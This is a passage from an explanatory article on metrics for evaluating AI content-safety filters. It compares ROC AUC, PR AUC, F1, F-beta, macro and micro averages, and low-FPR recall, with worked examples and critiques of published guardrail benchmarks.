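Such mistakes are hard to spot by comparing LLMs with each other, because they tend to agree. On harmful posts about US elections, *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026) found that models agreed with one another more than human raters did. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response* (2026), four LLM judges also agreed well, at 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect. Yet GPT-4o's most common disagreement with clinicians was to rate a response as having high potential for harm when they had rated it best practice.

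Models can also err by flagging too little. For *Manufactured Divisiveness* (2026), three experts labeled 102 posts chosen for being near the line between divisive and hateful. Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged only about a fifth of the posts that at least two experts flagged. The experts were unanimous on just 63% of the posts, so their majority vote is an uncertain standard too, but a jury of similar models would have recorded most of the expert-flagged posts as harmless.

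Finding a blind spot that raters share therefore requires labels from someone likely to see what they missed. *ExpGuard* (2026), a filter for specialized fields, came with a test set that domain experts had checked, because raters without the relevant training often struggle with technical terms. The experts agreed closely with labels from a group of LLMs, so LLMs may be able to supply some of the knowledge that ordinary raters lack. Statistical corrections for label error also need trustworthy outside labels for at least a sample of the items.

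## What do ROC AUC and PR AUC reward?

Even when everyone trusts the labels, a buyer comparing models across all thresholds has to choose between ROC AUC and PR AUC. ROC AUC (ROC stands for "receiver operating characteristic") is the area under the curve of recall against the false positive rate. PR AUC is the area under the curve of precision against recall.

### Building both curves from ten messages

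Suppose a filter scores ten messages, four of which break the rules. Sort them from the highest score to the lowest, then lower the threshold one message at a time. Each step adds one flag:

| Rank | Message | Recall | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Violation | 25% | 0% | 100% |
| 2 | Harmless | 25% | 17% | 50% |
| 3 | Violation | 50% | 17% | 67% |
| 4 | Violation | 75% | 17% | 75% |
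| 5 | Harmless | 75% | 33% | 60% |
| 6 | Harmless | 75% | 50% | 50% |
| 7 | Harmless | 75% | 67% | 43% |
| 8 | Violation | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| 9 | Harmless | 100% | 83% | 44% |
| 10 | Harmless | 100% | 100% | 40% |

On the ROC plot, each violation moves the curve up by a quarter and each harmless message moves it right by a sixth. The area under the curve is its average height over the six steps to the right, which is (25 + 75 + 75 + 75 + 100 + 100) / 6 = 75%, or 0.75.

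Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 24 ways to pair a violation with a harmless message, and the violation scores higher in 18 of them. ROC AUC is therefore a kind of pairwise agreement, but it uses only pairs of one violation and one harmless message, so it never compares an insult with a threat.

On the PR plot, each violation raises recall by 25 percentage points. The usual estimate of the area, average precision, is the mean of the precision at the four violations, or (100 + 67 + 75 + 50) / 4 = 73%.

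### Why only PR AUC depends on the base rate

Recall depends only on the violations and the FPR only on the harmless messages, so changing the mix of the two affects neither. Precision depends on the mix:

precision = (recall × base rate) / (recall × base rate + FPR × (1 − base rate))

Take a recall of 85% and an FPR of 0.5%, which is roughly Filter B's operating point in the two-filter example:

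| Base rate | Precision | False alarms per correct catch |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.4% | 0.006 |
| 1% | 63% | 0.6 |
| 0.01% | 1.7% | 59 |

The filter is the same in every row. A developer who tests it on a set that is half violations can truthfully report 99.4% precision, even though 98% of its flags will be wrong when a customer uses it against a very rare harm.

Making violations rarer can lower PR AUC without changing ROC AUC. If we replace each harmless message in the list of ten with ten harmless messages that score about the same, ROC AUC stays at 0.75. Precision stays at 100% at the first violation but falls to 17%, 23% and 9% at the other three, so PR AUC drops from 0.73 to 0.37.

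In *The receiver operating characteristic curve accurately assesses imbalanced datasets* (2024), Richardson, Trevizani and colleagues simulated three classifiers of different quality at base rates of 50%, 10% and 1%. Each classifier's typical ROC AUC stayed the same across base rates, but its PR AUC changed greatly. PR AUCs therefore can't be compared across test sets with different base rates. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare heart condition, gives the same warning.

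Some researchers try to correct PR AUC for the base rate. A filter that scores at random has a PR AUC equal to the base rate, so *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026), which tests detectors for language models' mistakes in using software tools, divides PR AUC by the base rate. But in the ten-message example, this ratio rises from 1.8 to 6.0 when the harmless messages multiply, even though the filter ranks messages no better. Richardson and colleagues tried subtracting the base rate, dividing by it and rescaling, but none worked, because the effect of the base rate depends on the shape of the curve. The area under the "precision-recall-gain" curve is a more elaborate correction, but *meval* (2025), which presents a toolbox for analyzing model performance, reports a previously undescribed problem with the original way of calculating it.

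ROC AUC stays constant only if the extra harmless messages resemble the ones already in the test. Suppose we add 54 harmless messages that all score below the original ten. The filter still makes the same six ranking errors, but now among 240 pairs, so ROC AUC rises from 0.75 to 0.975. PR AUC doesn't change. Richardson and colleagues saw the same pattern when they added easy negatives to a real biological dataset. They argue that ROC AUC should rise because the task has become easier. They are right, but this also lets a mediocre filter get an impressive ROC AUC on a test set full of greetings and recipe requests.

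### The case for PR AUC on rare content

The standard advice is to prefer PR AUC when the target class is rare. *Evaluating Supervised Machine Learning Models* (2026), a guide to choosing metrics, gives this advice, as does *VAE-Inf* (2026), which tests a method for imbalanced data on problems such as credit card fraud. Much of the advice goes back to *The relationship between Precision-Recall and ROC curves* (Davis and Goadrich, 2006), which argued that precision-recall curves are more informative on highly skewed data.

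The best argument for PR AUC is that ROC AUC gives most of its weight to thresholds a platform probably won't use. If a platform has a million harmless messages a day, an FPR of 1% means 10,000 false alarms a day, so the platform will probably choose a threshold with a lower FPR. But ROC AUC weights every part of the FPR axis equally, and 99% of that axis lies above 1%. A model can therefore have a higher ROC AUC than another because it does better at thresholds the platform is unlikely to use.

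Saito and Rehmsmeier (2015), in *The Precision-Recall Plot Is More Informative than the ROC Plot*, simulated two classifiers with the same ROC AUC of 0.8. The one that placed more of its positives at the very top of the list had the higher PR AUC. They also showed that a point on a ROC curve can look acceptable even when false alarms far outnumber correct catches. The classifier with the lower PR AUC reached 50% recall at an FPR of 16%. With 1,000 positives and 1,000 negatives, that meant 500 correct catches and 160 false alarms. With 10,000 negatives, the same point meant still 500 correct catches but 1,600 false alarms.

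They then compared real tools that search for microRNA genes, using 111 genuine genes and 13,444 other candidates:

| Tool | ROC AUC | PR AUC |
|---|---|---|
| RNAmicro | 0.886 | 0.054 |
| MiRFinder | 0.772 | 0.106 |

MiRFinder could find about a quarter of the genes while keeping about a quarter of its predictions correct. RNAmicro's precision was close to random guessing throughout. A biologist who can check only a few dozen candidates should choose MiRFinder, even though RNAmicro had the higher ROC AUC. But RNAmicro had better recall over a wide range of higher false positive rates, so someone who needed to find most of the genes and could tolerate thousands of false leads might reasonably choose it.

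The two areas can disagree like this only when the curves cross. Davis and Goadrich proved that if one model's curve is at least as high as another's everywhere on the ROC plot, the same is true on the PR plot, and vice versa. In the two-filter example, Filter A has a recall of 94% and a precision of 65%, and Filter B has 85% and 63%, at the same FPR. A is ahead on both plots at that point. If it's also ahead at the other thresholds, both areas will be larger for A, which misses 60 of the 100 threats.

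Richardson and colleagues accept that ROC AUC couldn't separate Saito and Rehmsmeier's simulated classifiers, but they blame the use of the whole area rather than the rarity of the positives. Measuring only the low-FPR part of the ROC curve separates the two classifiers without using the base rate. In their own antibody example, a leading model beat a simple baseline by 0.09 on PR AUC but only 0.02 on ROC AUC. When they balanced the data by resampling, the ROC AUCs stayed the same, so imbalance didn't cause the small gap.

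Neither ROC AUC nor PR AUC depends on the threshold an operator picks, so neither can show how many positive cases a model will miss at that threshold, though PR AUC's defenders sometimes credit it with more than it can show. *Benchmarking Open-Source Pathology Foundation Models for Breast Cancer Biomarker Prediction* reports models with a ROC AUC of 0.71 to 0.74 and a PR AUC of 0.41 to 0.45 on a marker with a base rate of about 21%. The low PR AUC does suggest the models are weak, but neither area shows that they caught only 7 to 8% of positive cases at the default threshold.

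### The theorems of McDermott and colleagues

In *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance*, McDermott, Zhang and colleagues (2024) dispute the standard advice that PR AUC is better for imbalanced data. They used language models to help search more than 1.5 million papers and found 424 that made this claim. Of these, 167 cited nothing in support, and another 135 cited only papers that don't make the claim. The most common citation was Davis and Goadrich, who had recommended the PR curve itself rather than the area under it, which reduces all the curve's trade-offs to one number.

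Their first theorem puts the two areas in the same form. Pick a violation at random and call its score *t*. Let FPR(*t*) be the share of harmless items that score above *t*, and let F(*t*) be the share of all items that do. Then:

ROC AUC = 1 − average of FPR(*t*)

PR AUC = 1 − (1 − base rate) × average of [FPR(*t*) / F(*t*)]

In the ten-message list, the FPR at the four violations is 0, 1/6, 1/6 and 4/6. The average is 1/4, so ROC AUC is 1 − 1/4 = 0.75. For PR AUC, we first divide each FPR by the share of messages flagged up to and including that violation (1/10, 3/10, 4/10 and 8/10). The results average 0.45. We multiply this by the harmless share, 0.6, to get 0.27, so PR AUC is 1 − 0.27 = 0.73.

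The base rate of a given test set is the same for every model, so the difference that matters when comparing models is the division by F(*t*). Near the top of the list, F(*t*) is small, so dividing by it gives false alarms there more weight. Further down, F(*t*) approaches 1 and the division has little effect.

The second theorem concerns what happens when a model improves. McDermott and colleagues define a mistake as a harmless item ranked immediately above a violation, and they fix it by swapping the two. The list of ten has one such mistake at ranks 2 and 3 and another at ranks 7 and 8. Fixing either one corrects a single pair out of 24, so ROC AUC rises by 0.042 both times. PR AUC rises by 0.083 for the upper mistake and only 0.018 for the lower one. If the violation starts at rank *r* and there are *k* violations at or above that rank, the gain in average precision is:

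gain = *k* / (*r* × (*r* − 1) × total number of violations)

Fixing the higher-scoring mistake usually brings the larger gain in PR AUC, but the theorem is wrong that it always does. In a list with four harmless items at the top, then four violations, one harmless item and one last violation, fixing the upper mistake adds 0.0100 to average precision and fixing the lower one adds 0.0111. The proof leaves out that a swap changes the number of items above the violation as well as the number of false alarms. The gain is proportional to the precision at the violation divided by the number of items above it, so the order can reverse when precision rises down the list, as it does here from 20% to 50%. In most rankings precision falls, so higher mistakes matter more to PR AUC.

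The third theorem applies this to two groups of items with different base rates, such as messages in two languages. It assumes that the model is perfectly calibrated on the group with the lower base rate, so that 30% of the items it scores at 0.3 in that group are violations. Such a model can rarely give high scores in that group. If the group's base rate is 0.01%, at most 0.02% of its items can score above 0.5. The mistakes near the top of the combined list therefore come almost entirely from the other group. As the lower base rate approaches zero, the probability that the most valuable mistake to fix involves only items from the other group approaches 1.

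A developer who picks models by PR AUC may therefore neglect a language or topic in which violations are rare. The proof relies on the ordering in the second theorem, so it has the same gap. McDermott and colleagues also call the assumption of perfect calibration restrictive. Severe violations are not a group in this sense, because a group must also include harmless items.

### Does selecting by PR AUC favor one group in practice?

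McDermott and colleagues tested the third theorem with simulations and real data. The simulated groups had base rates of 5% and 1%, and the starting ROC AUC was about 0.85. In one version, each group had 200 items, and they fixed 50 mistakes one at a time, choosing at random to improve ROC AUC and always choosing the highest-scoring mistake to improve PR AUC. In the other version, each group had 100 items. At each of 25 steps, they generated several slightly shuffled rankings and kept the one that scored best on the chosen metric.

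Over 20 simulated datasets, selection by ROC AUC improved both groups about equally, while selection by PR AUC favored the group with more violations. In the shuffling version, PR AUC selection made the ranking worse within the other group. Two features of the simulations weaken this evidence. The first version always fixes the highest-scoring mistake, which builds in the theorem's answer. Also, 1% of 100 or 200 items is only one or two violations, so a single item could largely determine the result for the rarer group.

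The real data came from four standard datasets on income, reoffending, bar exam results and deaths in intensive care, each grouped by sex and by race. For each one, the team trained models with ten weightings of the two groups and 50 random settings per weighting, and repeated this on 20 splits of the data. They checked whether models with a high overall PR AUC tended to favor the group with the higher base rate more than models with a high overall ROC AUC did.

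The results were mixed where the groups had similar base rates. Where the rates differed more, PR AUC favored the group with the higher base rate more strongly (rank correlation 0.905 across the eight comparisons). But the base rates ran from 9.3% to 96.5%, so none of these datasets resembles a search for rare threats. The experiments make the bias plausible for content filters but don't show how large it would be.

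### Severe content that scores low

Based on these results, McDermott and colleagues recommend ROC AUC when misses do much more harm than false alarms, as in early cancer screening, because the mistakes that cause misses are at low scores. They recommend PR AUC when false alarms are the bigger problem and fairness between groups isn't a concern, as when chemists pick a few molecules for expensive tests.

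This matters for filters because some of the worst content, such as a threat in coded language, scores low because the model hasn't learned to recognize it. Improvements at low scores raise PR AUC the least, even though they are the most valuable kind when misses do serious harm. ROC AUC is only a partial remedy because it weights corrections at low scores the same as any others, when a metric for harmful misses should weight them more.

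The advice also assumes that the operator will set a low threshold, and many platforms can't afford to. Consider one threat among the million messages of the two-filter example, and suppose that nearly all the other violations score higher. Each violation contributes one ten-thousandth of its own term to either area:

| Harmless messages that outscore the threat | Its term in ROC AUC | Its term in PR AUC |
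|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| 10% | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| 0.5% | 0.995 | 0.67 |

Moving the threat from the first row to the second does much more for ROC AUC, while moving it from the second to the third does much more for PR AUC. If the platform can tolerate an FPR of only about 0.5%, only the second move gets the threat caught, so PR AUC is the better guide. If the filter is a fast first stage that can pass 10% of harmless traffic to a slower model, the first move is the one that matters, so ROC AUC is better. The choice between the areas therefore depends more on how many false alarms the operator can handle than on how rare the violations are. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* makes a similar case for average precision, on the grounds that a screening tool operates at the top of the list.

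A buyer can't rely on ROC AUC or PR AUC to detect a filter that fails only on the worst content. For example, a filter might score all 9,900 insults above every harmless message and all 100 threats below every harmless message. It would have to flag every harmless message to catch a single threat. Its ROC AUC and PR AUC would still both be 0.99, because threats are only 1% of the violations and both areas average over violations.

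### Hand's objection to ROC AUC

The statistician David Hand raised a different problem in 2009. He argued that ROC AUC contains hidden assumptions about how serious each kind of error is, and that these assumptions differ from model to model. The metric seems neutral because nobody has to specify them.

His argument starts with an operator who knows what each error costs and picks the threshold with the lowest total cost. On a smooth ROC curve, that threshold is where the slope satisfies:

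slope = (cost of a false alarm × number of harmless items) / (cost of a miss × number of violations)

If there are 99 harmless messages per violation and a miss is as bad as 99 false alarms, the best threshold is where the slope of the ROC curve is 1. If a miss is as bad as 990 false alarms, the best threshold is where the slope is 0.1, which means accepting more false alarms.

Hand showed that ROC AUC is equivalent to an average of this lowest cost over many possible cost ratios, with weights that depend on the model's own scores. Comparing two filters by ROC AUC can therefore amount to judging one as if misses were fairly minor and the other as if they were serious. The harm from a missed threat depends on the platform and its users, so it shouldn't change with the filter. Hand's proposed replacement, the H-measure, uses the same weights for every model.

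Peter Flach, José Hernández-Orallo and Cèsar Ferri replied in 2011 that the problem comes from assuming an ideal choice of threshold. If the operator instead uses the score of a randomly chosen item as the threshold, and all cost settings are equally likely, ROC AUC tracks the expected cost in the same way for every model. The objection also doesn't apply if ROC AUC is treated purely as a measure of ranking, which involves no costs.

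Both replies are mathematically sound, but they are of little help to someone buying a filter. No sensible platform picks its threshold at random, and a platform that cares about threats doesn't consider every weighting of misses against false alarms equally likely. The ranking interpretation is consistent because it leaves out how much harm a miss does, which the buyer still has to consider.

### PR AUC in current filter benchmarks

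*SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025) uses PR AUC to compare how well 20 models detect harmful requests and responses in seven Southeast Asian languages and English. For most models, it calculates a score from the probabilities the model assigns to the words "safe" and "unsafe". Each item exists in both English and a local language, so different base rates don't distort comparisons between languages. PR AUC was about 5 to 6 points lower, out of 100, in the local languages.

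Scores from different parts of the benchmark are harder to compare. GPT-4o scored 98.9 on English prompts that local people wrote about their own cultures, and 65.2 on English prompts that asked for culturally harmful content. The second set contains more prompts labeled "sensitive", which the benchmark counts as safe when it tests prompts. That probably lowers the base rate, and therefore the PR AUC of random guessing, so part of the drop may be unrelated to the model. The other two sets are roughly balanced between safe and harmful items. PR AUC has no special advantage there, and a high score is weak evidence of how the same filter would perform on rare violations.

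Many commercial filters return only a category such as low, medium or high, or a whole number from 0 to 7. Tasawong and colleagues convert these to numbers, but a filter with three levels gives a curve with only a few points, and the area depends heavily on how one joins them. Davis and Goadrich showed that joining the points with straight lines is wrong on a PR plot, and Saito and Rehmsmeier warn that the error matters most when the points are far apart.

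Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) decided against using PR AUC to compare 19 filters in *POLY-GUARD*. Some commercial filters, including Microsoft's Azure Content Safety and Amazon's Bedrock Guardrail, gave them no explicit scores to rank, so they couldn't draw a curve for those filters. They also point out that the word probabilities from filters based on language models may not be calibrated. This reason is weaker, because PR AUC depends only on the order of the scores, which can be right even when the scores are badly calibrated. The researchers instead report recall, FPR and F1, which require only yes-or-no decisions from each filter.

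## What does F1 assume about the cost of a miss?

F1, one of the scores Kang and colleagues chose, is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, an average that stays close to the lower of the two. A filter with perfect precision and 10% recall has an F1 of 0.18, while their ordinary average would be 0.55.

F1 comes from research on search engines. Powers (2015), in *What the F-measure doesn't measure*, traces it to van Rijsbergen's work in the 1970s and its popularity to later text-retrieval competitions. A search engine correctly leaves out nearly all the documents in its collection, so the measure ignores those documents. Content filters are in a similar position because nearly everything they check is harmless.

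### What the formula counts

Written with the cells of the confusion matrix, the score is:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

In the two-filter example, Filter A's F1 is 2 × 9,440 / (2 × 9,440 + 5,000 + 560), or 0.77, and Filter B's is 0.72. A again scores higher, even though it misses most of the threats.

Each miss (FN) and each false alarm (FP) adds one to the denominator. Harmless messages that the filter correctly passes don't appear in the formula, so adding a million correctly passed greetings wouldn't change its F1. Severity doesn't appear either, so F1, like kappa, counts a missed threat the same as a missed insult.

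Two filters can make the same number of errors and still have different F1 scores. Filter A makes 5,560 errors, most of them false alarms. A filter with no false alarms and 5,560 misses would have an F1 of only 0.61. *Analysis and Comparison of Classification Metrics* (Ferrer, 2022) shows that when two systems tie on total errors, F1 always favors the one that flags more. Ferrer considers this odd and recommends stating explicitly how much each type of error should count. For a safety filter, though, the bias is at least in the right direction, because it favors the filter with fewer misses.

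### The cost ratio behind the best threshold

A new miss lowers F1 more than a new false alarm does. The formula gives both errors the same weight, but a miss also removes a correct catch from the numerator. One more false alarm would lower A's F1 by 0.000032, while turning one catch into a miss would lower it by 0.000050, about 1.6 times as much.

The same ratio appears when a developer picks the threshold that gives the highest F1, which *Is F1 Score Suboptimal for Cybersecurity Models?* (Marwah, Narayanan and colleagues, 2024) describes as common practice. Suppose the filter's scores are calibrated, so that a message scored at 0.3 has a 30% chance of being a violation. The denominator of F1 is the number of flagged messages plus the number of violations. Flagging one more message adds 1 to the denominator, and it adds 2 to the numerator if the message is a violation. For a message with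 score *s*, the numerator grows by 2*s* on average, so F1 rises when 2*s* is greater than the current F1.

The threshold that maximizes F1 is therefore half the highest F1 the filter can reach, as Lipton, Elkan and Naryanaswamy (2014) proved in *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score*.

Now consider an operator who wants to minimize cost. Flagging the message risks a false alarm, with probability 1 − *s*, and passing it risks a miss, with probability *s*. Flagging is cheaper when:

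*s* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The two thresholds are the same when:

cost of a miss / cost of a false alarm = 2 / F1 − 1

| Best F1 the filter can reach | Threshold that gives it | False alarms that one miss is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.77 | 0.39 | 1.6 |
| 0.50 | 0.25 | 3 |
| 0.10 | 0.05 | 19 |

The result holds even without perfect calibration. Puthiya Parambath, Usunier and Grandvalet proved in *Optimizing Pseudo-Linear Performance Measures* (2015) that, for any dataset and any set of classifiers, the classifier with the highest F1 also has the lowest error total under these weights.

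For severe content, these ratios are far too low. If a missed threat is as bad as 1,000 false alarms, a platform should flag any message with more than about a 0.1% chance of being a threat. A filter tuned to maximize F1, with a best score of 0.77, would let through a message with a one-in-three chance of being a threat. Marwah and colleagues give a comparable case from computer security, where missing ransomware can cost several orders of magnitude more than having an analyst check a false alarm.

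The ratio also depends on how well the filter performs, when it should depend on how much harm a miss does. Hand objected to ROC AUC on similar grounds. With F1, misses count for less as the filter gets better. Suppose a developer improves a filter's detection of insults, and the filter's best F1 rises from 0.5 to 0.9. The threshold that maximizes F1 then rises from 0.25 to 0.45. A coded threat that was flagged with a score of 0.3 now passes, even though it still scores 0.3. Insults are 99% of the violations in the two-filter example, so they largely determine the threshold that applies to threats.

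Rare violations also make the best threshold hard to find. Lipton and colleagues simulated a filter whose scores were pure noise. Flagging everything gives such a filter its highest expected F1. But when violations were rare enough, the threshold with the highest F1 on a million test items usually flagged only a small fraction of them, because a few violations that got high scores by chance were enough to make a very strict threshold look best.

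### How the base rate changes F1

*Master your Metrics with Calibration* (2019) points out that F1, like PR AUC, changes with the base rate because it includes precision. The table below compares the filter from the earlier precision example, which has a recall of 85% and an FPR of 0.5%, with one that flags everything.

| Base rate | F1 at 85% recall and 0.5% FPR | F1 of a filter that flags everything |
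|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.92 | 0.67 |
| 1% | 0.72 | 0.02 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 0.0002 |

A filter that flags everything has perfect recall and a precision equal to the base rate *p*, so its F1 is 2*p*/(1 + *p*). On a balanced test set, its F1 is 0.67, even though it doesn't separate harmful content from harmless content.

This has affected a published benchmark, *R-Judge* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2024), in which language models read records of AI agents at work, such as an agent handling someone's email, and judge whether the agent acted safely. *R-Judge* ranked the models by F1 and reported that only GPT-4o, with 74.5 out of 100, clearly beat a coin flip, which scored 51.3. But 52.7% of the records were unsafe, so always answering "unsafe" would have scored 69.0 and come second among the 11 models. Llama-2-7b nearly did this on the part of the benchmark about deliberate attacks. It called more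 than 92% of the safe records unsafe and still scored 63.0, not far behind the 65.7 of a newer Llama model that correctly called two-thirds of the safe records safe.

In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) audited the benchmark with 21 models. Always answering "unsafe" scored a higher F1 (0.690) than five of the models, though all five could tell safe records from unsafe ones to some degree. OpenAI's o3-mini, which correctly passed 97% of the safe records, scored 0.702. Llama-3.1-8B passed only 4% of them, but its other published results imply an F1 of about 0.70 too.

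The low score for o3-mini is partly fair, since its results imply that it missed about 45% of the unsafe records. Llama-3.1-8B missed almost none, but only because it flagged nearly everything. Wang and colleagues also report balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of harmless records not flagged. It is 0.76 for o3-mini, 0.52 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.5 for a model that always gives the same answer.

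Tests of content filters have the same weakness when about half their items are harmful. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, Mo, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested nine filters on a large set of conversations without first training them on it. The reported accuracy and F1 figures imply that at least 58% of the conversations were unsafe, so flagging everything would have earned an F1 of at least 0.73. Five filters scored lower. ShieldGemma-9B scored 0.76, but its figures imply that it flagged about 80% of the harmless conversations.

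### F-beta puts more weight on misses

The F-beta score is a version of F1 with an adjustable weight, β:

Fβ = (1 + β²)TP / ((1 + β²)TP + β²FN + FP)

F1 is the Fβ score with β set to 1. In F2 each miss counts four times as much as a false alarm in the denominator, and in F3 nine times. The best threshold falls as β rises, and *Optimal rates for F-score binary classification* (2019) shows that it can't exceed 1/(1 + β²), which is 0.2 for F2 and 0.1 for F3. Under the cost weights that Puthiya Parambath and colleagues derived, one miss counts as much as (1 + β²)/Fβ − 1 false alarms, or about 5 when the best F2 is 0.8.

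*RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for tools that scan software for security flaws, argues for F3 in high-risk settings because an attacker needs only one missed flaw. But developers seldom use a weighted version. Marwah and colleagues suggest this is because it's hard to work out the right β from how bad a miss is compared with a false alarm.

Using F-beta in the two-filter example makes the wrong choice look better:

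| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| F2 | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| F3 | 0.90 | 0.82 |

A's lead grows because A has fewer misses in total, and β gives a missed insult the same weight as a missed threat. Raising β further doesn't fix this. To make a miss count about 1,000 times as much as a false alarm, β would have to be about 32. That weight might be reasonable for threats, but it would also apply to the 9,900 insults. Flagging all million messages would then score 0.91, ahead of B's 0.85.

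### Averaging over harm categories

Some filters also identify which kind of rule a message breaks, so each category has its own F1. Micro F1 and macro F1 are two common ways to get a single overall score. Micro F1 adds up the catches, misses and false alarms from all categories and applies the formula once. Macro F1 is the plain average of the category scores.

Suppose the filters in the two-filter example label each violation they catch as an insult or a threat, always correctly, and that 100 of each filter's 5,000 false alarms are labeled as threats:

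| | Filter A | Filter B |
|---|---|---|
| F1 on insults | 0.78 | 0.72 |
| F1 on threats | 0.33 | 0.64 |
| Micro F1 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| Macro F1 | 0.56 | 0.68 |

Threats barely affect the micro average. A's micro F1 would be 0.776 if it caught every threat and 0.770 if it caught none. Switching off threat detection would even raise A's score slightly, because it would also remove the false alarms labeled as threats. Only 40 of A's 140 threat flags (29%) are correct, which is less than half its micro F1, so on balance those flags lower the score.

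B scores higher on the macro average because threats make up half of it. In real benchmarks, the choice of average can matter a lot for rare categories. Of the 10,647 conversations in Mo and colleagues' collection that fall in exactly one harm category, 2,259 involve hate speech or harassment and 70 involve child abuse. Macro F1 gives both categories the same weight.

Maximizing macro F1, however, can make a detector flag far too much. Lipton and colleagues tested a program that assigned subject labels to biomedical articles, choosing from 26,853 labels. When they set the thresholds to maximize macro F1, the program attached several very rare labels, including "Platypus", to more than a third of the test articles. It had no useful information about those labels, and a detector without information gets its best F1 by flagging everything. A platform that tuned its filter this way could end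 up with a threat detector that flags nearly every message, while good results in other categories kept the macro average reasonably high.

A macro average can also hide weak categories. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPUDeployable Safety Classification* (2026) reports a macro F1 of 0.556 for Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B, but the scores for its seven categories range from 0.38 to 0.78. Larger and smaller models did poorly on the same categories, so the category definitions may be part of the reason. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) recommends looking at the results for each class. *Case as Judge* (2026), a paper on a content moderation method, defines worst-label recall, the lowest recall of any class, to go with macro F1.

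Macro-averaged F1 does not separate severe from mild violations within a category. If insults and threats both count as "harassment", a missed threat lowers the score as much as a missed insult.

"Macro F1" can also mean the average of the F1 for violations and the F1 for harmless items, and it often does when there are only two classes, as in *Balanced Accuracy* (2025). In the two-filter example, a filter that flags nothing has a macro F1 of 0.50 by that definition, because its F1 for harmless messages is almost 1.

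### Where F1 is a reasonable choice

F1's main advantage over accuracy is that a useless filter can't score well when violations are rare. On the million messages in the two-filter example, a filter that flags nothing gets an F1 of 0, and one that flags everything gets 0.02. The R-Judge problem arises because more than half of the benchmark's records are unsafe.

Marwah and colleagues also defend using precision rather than the false positive rate in F1, because precision directly shows how much of a reviewer's work is wasted. They consider F1 effective when misses and false alarms are about equally harmful. A spam filter might come close to meeting this condition, since losing a real email can be as annoying as receiving an unwanted one.

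Developers sometimes need a single number, for example to pick the winner of a contest. Lipton and colleagues accept this but note that reporting precision and recall separately is more informative. Two filters with the same F1 can have quite different miss rates, so some developers now publish both. *ExpGuard*, which presents a filter for finance, healthcare and law, reports F1 scores and a miss rate of 10.5% on its specialist test. It describes the miss rate as the most critical figure where safety is at stake.

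## Which metrics look at the tail?

A developer can get almost any miss rate by lowering the threshold far enough, so a miss rate means little without the false positive rate. One remedy is to fix the false positive rate at a low value and report the filter's recall at that rate. This is sometimes described as testing the "tail" of the data, but "tail" can mean either the few harmless items that the filter scores highest or the few violations that do the most harm. The high-scoring harmless items determine how low the threshold can go when false alarms must be rare. A metric can depend heavily on these items and hardly at all on the most harmful violations.

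### Recall at a fixed false positive rate

This metric is the filter's recall at the lowest threshold that flags no more than a chosen share of the harmless items. In the earlier list of ten messages, the violations were at ranks 1, 3, 4 and 8, and the other six messages were harmless. If the filter may flag one of the six, the threshold can drop to just above the second harmless message, at rank 5, and recall is 75%. If it may flag none, recall is 25%.

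*ExpGuard* reports recall at limits of 1% and 5%. On its specialist test, the filter caught 86.2% of harmful prompts at the 1% limit and 91.3% at the 5% limit.

Iris Content Guard gives each item 14 scores, one per category of harm. To test it, Ovalle and colleagues took each item's highest score and found the lowest threshold that flagged no more than 5% of safe items. Some of the other models they tested write a verdict instead of a score, so they used the probabilities those models assign to the verdict words. With reasoning models, these probabilities tend to cluster near 0 or 1, which makes the 5% limit hard to meet. If a model gives nearly the same top score to 8% of safe items and to most violations, a threshold strict enough to remove the extra false alarms will probably miss many violations too.

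A sensible limit depends on how much content the operator handles. In the two-filter example, flagging 5% of the harmless messages would produce 49,500 false alarms, or about five for every violation on the platform.

Much of the argument for this metric comes from research on privacy. *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* (Carlini, Chien and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that try to determine whether a particular record was in a model's training data. Researchers had usually graded these attacks by accuracy or ROC AUC. The paper compares two hypothetical attacks, one that identifies 0.1% of people with certainty and guesses about the rest, and another that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone. Both have the same accuracy, but only the first seriously threatens anyone's privacy.

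Carlini and colleagues found a similar problem in a real attack, which was right 60% of the time overall but only 48% of the time on the 1% of records it rated most likely to be in the training data. At an FPR of 0.1%, its recall was zero. They therefore recommended reporting recall at a very low FPR, such as 0.1% or 0.001%, and noted that many areas of computer security already designed their methods around low FPRs. *LeakBoost* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of attack, calls this focus on low FPRs the convention and treats ROC AUC as supplementary.

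The argument applies only partly to content filters. An attacker who exposes a few people has succeeded, even if the attack fails on everyone else, but a filter that catches only 0.1% of threats with certainty is nearly useless. Filters need a low false positive rate because reviewers have limited time and users have limited patience. Setting the limit on false positives lower than these constraints require only makes the filter miss more threats.

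### Partial ROC AUC

Partial ROC AUC covers a range of low false positive rates instead of a single one. It is the area under the ROC curve between an FPR of 0 and some limit. Dividing the area by the limit gives the average recall over that range:

average recall = area under the ROC curve from 0 to the limit / limit

In the ten-message list, suppose the filter may flag at most two of the six harmless messages, an FPR of 33%. Recall is 25% over the first half of that range and 75% over the second half. The area is (0.25 + 0.75) / 6 = 0.17, and the average recall is 0.50. The scikit-learn library rescales the area so that random guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect filter scores 1, which gives 0.70 here. Readers need to know which scale a published figure uses.

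*LeakBoost* argues that partial ROC AUC is more stable and informative because it summarizes a range of thresholds. Ovalle and colleagues used it, with a limit of 10%, to decide how many layers of a language model to keep in their filter. They trained simple classifiers on the model's internal state after each of its 32 layers. For both requests and responses, the classifiers at layer 18 scored higher than those at the last layer, so the team removed the last 14 layers.

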